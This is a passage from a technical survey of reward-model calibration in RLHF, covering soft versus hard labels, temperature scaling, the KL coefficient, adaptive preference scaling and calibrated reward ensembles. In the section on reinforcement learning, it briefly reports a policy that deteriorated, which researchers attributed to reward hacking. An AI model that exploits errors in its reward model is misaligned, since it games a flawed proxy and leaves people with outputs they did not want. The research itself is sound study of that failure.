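A model that fits its labels perfectly is calibrated only to the source of those labels. If an AI judge gives a preference 0.95 but only 80% of people share it, a model that reproduces the 0.95 has no calibration error when tested on more of the judge's labels. Testing against people's preferences can expose this bias. *CHARM* (2025) uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from different language models. It compares the win rates implied by these ratings with those implied by a reward model's scores,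 and finds that reward models overvalue some language models' answers. Its correction brings the two sets of win rates closer together. Such a bias can give the worse answer the higher score, and rescaling the scores cannot fix that.

### Measurements with hard and soft labels

Direct comparisons of how hard and soft labels affect calibration are few. The clearest is by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair, using either the share of votes or the majority verdict as the label. PersonalLLM's "votes" come from ten reward models, and the other datasets have human annotators. The table gives the log-loss on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a second preference benchmark, for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters:

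| Training data and model | RewardBench, soft | RewardBench, hard | PPE-P, soft | PPE-P, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 0.726 | 1.130 | 0.696 | 0.888 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 0.596 | 0.582 | 0.679 | 0.678 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 0.814 | 0.895 | 0.883 | 1.002 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 0.722 | 1.276 | 0.759 | 1.232 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 0.584 | 0.899 | 0.663 | 0.911 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 0.416 | 0.438 | 0.732 | 0.669 |

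Training with soft labels gives a lower log-loss than training with hard labels in nine of the twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. All three exceptions come from HelpSteer2. Neither kind of label has a clear advantage in accuracy. The 1B model trained on MultiPref ranked only 44.7% of RewardBench pairs correctly with soft labels, against 58.6% with hard ones. Its log-loss was still lower with soft labels, because its scores stayed close together and its mistakes were less confident.

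Seven of the twelve soft-label results nevertheless have a worse log-loss than assigning each response a probability of 0.5. On PPE-P, the model trained on HelpSteer3 was right 59% of the time. If it had assigned a probability of 0.59 to the response it scored higher in every pair, its log-loss would have been 0.677 instead of 0.883. Soft labels and a proper loss did not prevent serious overconfidence on new kinds of data. Both benchmarks record only the winner of each pair, so the comparison also does not measure how well either model predicts the share of judges who disagree.

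Binary labels do not always lead to poor calibration. *RewardUQ* trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on binary UltraFeedback labels and found an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench for every method it tested. One of these methods used DPO's implicit reward, averaged over versions of the network with random connections switched off. But the paper had first discarded all settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data, so these models were selected for calibration. The smaller models mostly predicted values near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident otherwise. For DPO, there seems to be no published test of whether soft labels bring sigmoid(βh) closer to human vote shares.

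*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 5.2% for its best model and 26.7% for a baseline. These figures are for predictions of whether a single response is bad, normal or good. They don't show whether a score difference predicts a preference.

### Rescaling after training

The simplest repair is to divide every score difference by a temperature T, as in distillation:

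p = sigmoid(s / T)

A developer chooses the temperature T that minimises the log-loss on held-out votes. For the model with tripled scores, T = 3 restores the correct predictions. The votes have to be new because training has already adjusted the overall scale of the scores to the training pairs. If training has reached a finite minimum, the best temperature on those pairs is 1.

Platt scaling adds a constant and uses sigmoid(as + b). *WildReward* (2026) fitted a and b on half of an RM-Bench test set and measured an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. This low error shows only that two fitted parameters were enough for pairs from the same benchmark, not whether the raw scores were calibrated. If each pair is entered in both orders, b should be zero, because otherwise the probabilities for the two orders would not add up to 1.

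One temperature can't correct errors that differ between prompts. Suppose a score difference of 2 corresponds to a share of 0.88 for arithmetic and 0.73 for poetry, because people agree less about poems. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the best single temperature is about 1.4, which gives a predicted share of 0.81 for both. The ECE for these pairs is then zero, although the model is underconfident about arithmetic and overconfident about poetry by about 0.07 each. Computing the ECE separately for each kind of prompt would reveal these errors.

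There is some evidence that real reward models score responses on different scales for different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The relation between a response's score and its rank among the 100 varied from prompt to prompt. Rank is not the share of annotators who prefer a response, so this result does not show how inaccurate the predicted preferences were.

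*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one is correct. It converted the scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to several options by dividing each exponentiated score by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Models with a low expected calibration error (ECE) also tended to be accurate. This link was strong for safety and staying on topic but weak for mathematics and following precise instructions. The paper suggests that confidence tracks correctness less well in mathematics because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.

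Fang and colleagues let the scale vary by response. Their reward model predicts a mean score r and a standard deviation σ for each response, and the preference probability is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Since comparisons determine only the ratio of score difference to noise, the researchers added two labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. With thresholds based on ratings by the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the log-loss of the HelpSteer3 1B model on RewardBench fell from 0.814 to 0.631. Part of this gain may come from the extra supervision, since the judge's own ratings reached 0.336 on that benchmark.

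### Why the scale matters to reinforcement learning

The scale of a reward model's scores affects the second stage of training because the KL penalty has a fixed coefficient, β. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by exp(s/β), where s is the difference between their scores. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 1, calibrated scores for the seven-to-three vote produce a policy that chooses the majority's answer 70% of the time. Tripling the scores raises this to 93%. At β = 0.1, even the calibrated scores give 99.98%, so calibrated rewards do not by themselves preserve minority preferences.

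A developer who tunes β for each reward model can ignore the overall scale of the scores, because a larger β offsets larger scores. But replacing the reward model without retuning β may produce a very different policy. Tuning β does not help when the scale varies by prompt. If scores for poetry are twice as large as they should be, the KL penalty on poetry prompts is effectively half as strong as intended.

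An experiment by Fang and colleagues may show this effect. When they used reward models trained on MultiPref to pick the best of several responses, which depends only on the order of the scores, hard and soft labels gave similar results. But in reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.02, the policy trained on the hard-label scores soon deteriorated. The researchers attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. However, the hard-label model also produced larger score differences, which weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Separating the two explanations would require a run with rescaled scores.

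For DPO, fitting a temperature after training changes only how a developer interprets the implicit reward. The model's likelihoods, and therefore its answers, stay the same.

### A scale factor for each pair

Adaptive preference scaling changes the scale during training. The method comes from Hong, Li and colleagues, in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a paper at the 2024 NeurIPS conference. For a recorded win, the loss is

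−τ log sigmoid(s/τ) + ρτ

Here τ is a scale factor for the pair, unrelated to the penalty in IPO, and ρ is a negative constant. Each training step first finds the τ between τ₀ and τ_max that minimizes the loss, then updates the model. The loss is convex in τ, so a few iterations are enough to find it.

Setting the slope of the loss with respect to τ to zero gives H(sigmoid(s/τ)) = −ρ, where H is the entropy. At ρ = −0.5, the solution for a correctly ranked pair is sigmoid(s/τ) = 0.8, so τ grows in proportion to s. If τ is limited to between 0.1 and 5, as in the researchers' plots, a recorded win pushes s up with a constant force of 0.2 from s = 0.14 to s = 6.9. Over the same range, the force from the ordinary loss falls from 0.47 to 0.001.

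If a share q of judges prefers the first output, the target is s = τ logit(q). The researchers prove that τ ends at its lower limit when the entropy of q is above −ρ and at its upper limit when the entropy is below −ρ. With the same settings, the targets are:

| Share q | Ordinary target for s | Adaptive target for s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 0.79 | 1.32 | 0.13 |
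| 0.81 | 1.45 | 7.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 10.99 |

The target jumps at a share of about 0.8. Applying the ordinary sigmoid to these scores would give 0.52 for a share of 0.7 and 0.999 for a share of 0.81, so they are much further from calibrated probabilities than ordinary scores are. A variant with a penalty on τ² removes the jump.

The researchers' method applies a large τ to clear preferences to stretch their scores, and does not aim for calibration. They contrast it with adaptive temperature scaling, which applies a large temperature to uncertain cases to shrink their scores. They discard τ after training and use only the scores for reinforcement learning. They report better policies in simulated robot control and, with a DPO version, in text generation with Llama 2 7B. They also report that selecting a reward model by its accuracy leads to better policies with their loss. These results support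 stretching the scores as a training technique, but anyone who needs probabilities would have to convert the scores back.

### An ensemble that reproduces the vote shares

When β is small, a single reward function turns a 70% majority into near certainty. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) replace the single function with a weighted set of reward functions and train a separate policy on each. A developer can then show users several answers, choose the policy that suits a user, or sample policies according to their weights.

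The ensemble's prediction p̂ for a pair is the total weight of the functions that score y₁ higher. To reproduce the seven-to-three vote, functions with 70% of the weight must favour y₁, by any margin. The researchers call an ensemble ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − q)² over pairs is at most ε, where q is the true share of annotators who prefer y₁. This is stricter than ECE because errors on different pairs cannot cancel.

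An ensemble of about 1/(4ε) reward functions is provably enough to achieve a mean squared error of ε. Suppose k annotators are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k. For any pair of responses, the ensemble's score p̂ is then the share of the k annotators who prefer one response to the other, with a variance of at most 1/(4k). At least one such ensemble must do as well as the average, so 25 functions can achieve ε = 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points. The proof shows that this ensemble exists but not how to find it, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with every vote share known.

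Another theorem limits the influence of extreme functions. For any b ≥ 2, a function is an outlier if its rate of disagreement with a random annotator exceeds b times the lowest possible rate plus (b + 1)√ε. Outliers have at most 1/(b − 1) of the weight, and removing them leaves an error of at most (√ε + 1/(b − 1))². The outlier threshold is loose. If ε = 0.01, b = 4 and the best function disagrees with annotators 25% of the time, the threshold is 150%, so no function can be an outlier.

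A final theorem bounds the gap between the error on the training votes and the error on new pairs, apart from a constant that accounts for sampling noise in the votes. The bound depends on the complexity of the reward functions and is probably uninformative for the 8-billion-parameter language models in the experiments.

The training procedure builds the ensemble one function at a time:

1. Train a reward model by minimising the squared error between sigmoid(s) and the observed vote share.
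2. Subtract the ensemble's prediction from the vote share of each pair.
3. Train another reward model by fitting its sigmoid(s) to these residuals.
4. Choose new weights for all the functions to minimise the squared error, and return to step 2.

Step 3 as printed is flawed if each pair appears in only one order. A residual of 0.1 means the ensemble favours y₁ too little, but fitting sigmoid(s) to 0.1 produces a function that favours y₂. Entering the pair in both orders would move the target to 0.6, so the fitted function would favour y₁.

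Halpern and colleagues trained eight functions on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. They compared the error on held-out prompts with the lowest error possible for a single function that always predicts 0 or 1. Ensembles of two to four functions had lower error than this on every dataset, and the gains levelled off at about six functions.

The floor is easy to beat when judges disagree. On a seven-to-three vote, predicting 1 has a squared error of 0.09, while predicting 0.5 has an error of only 0.04. For a majority share m, the difference between the two errors is exactly 0.75 − m, so the average majority share in each dataset shows how an even split would compare:

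| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Floor minus error of always predicting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

On MultiPref, two functions that always disagreed would beat the floor by a wide margin without learning anything about people. The result on Reddit summaries is more convincing. The experiments did not include a comparison between the ensembles and sigmoid(s) from a single model trained on soft labels, which can predict 0.7 directly. They therefore do not show that an ensemble is better calibrated than an ordinary reward model.

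When the researchers used the functions to score 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the functions ranked the responses differently, though the rankings were closest on the Reddit data. An ensemble can therefore support distinct policies, which a single calibrated score cannot.

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a model can predict the preference split for every pair correctly and still be wrong about how often each output is people's first choice. *Calibrated Preference Learning* gives an example with three outputs, where all six possible rankings are equally common. A model assigns a probability of 1/3 each to one ranking and its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly predicts an even split for every pair, but it gives the output in the middle of the two most probable rankings a 1/6 chance of coming first, when the true figure is 1/3.
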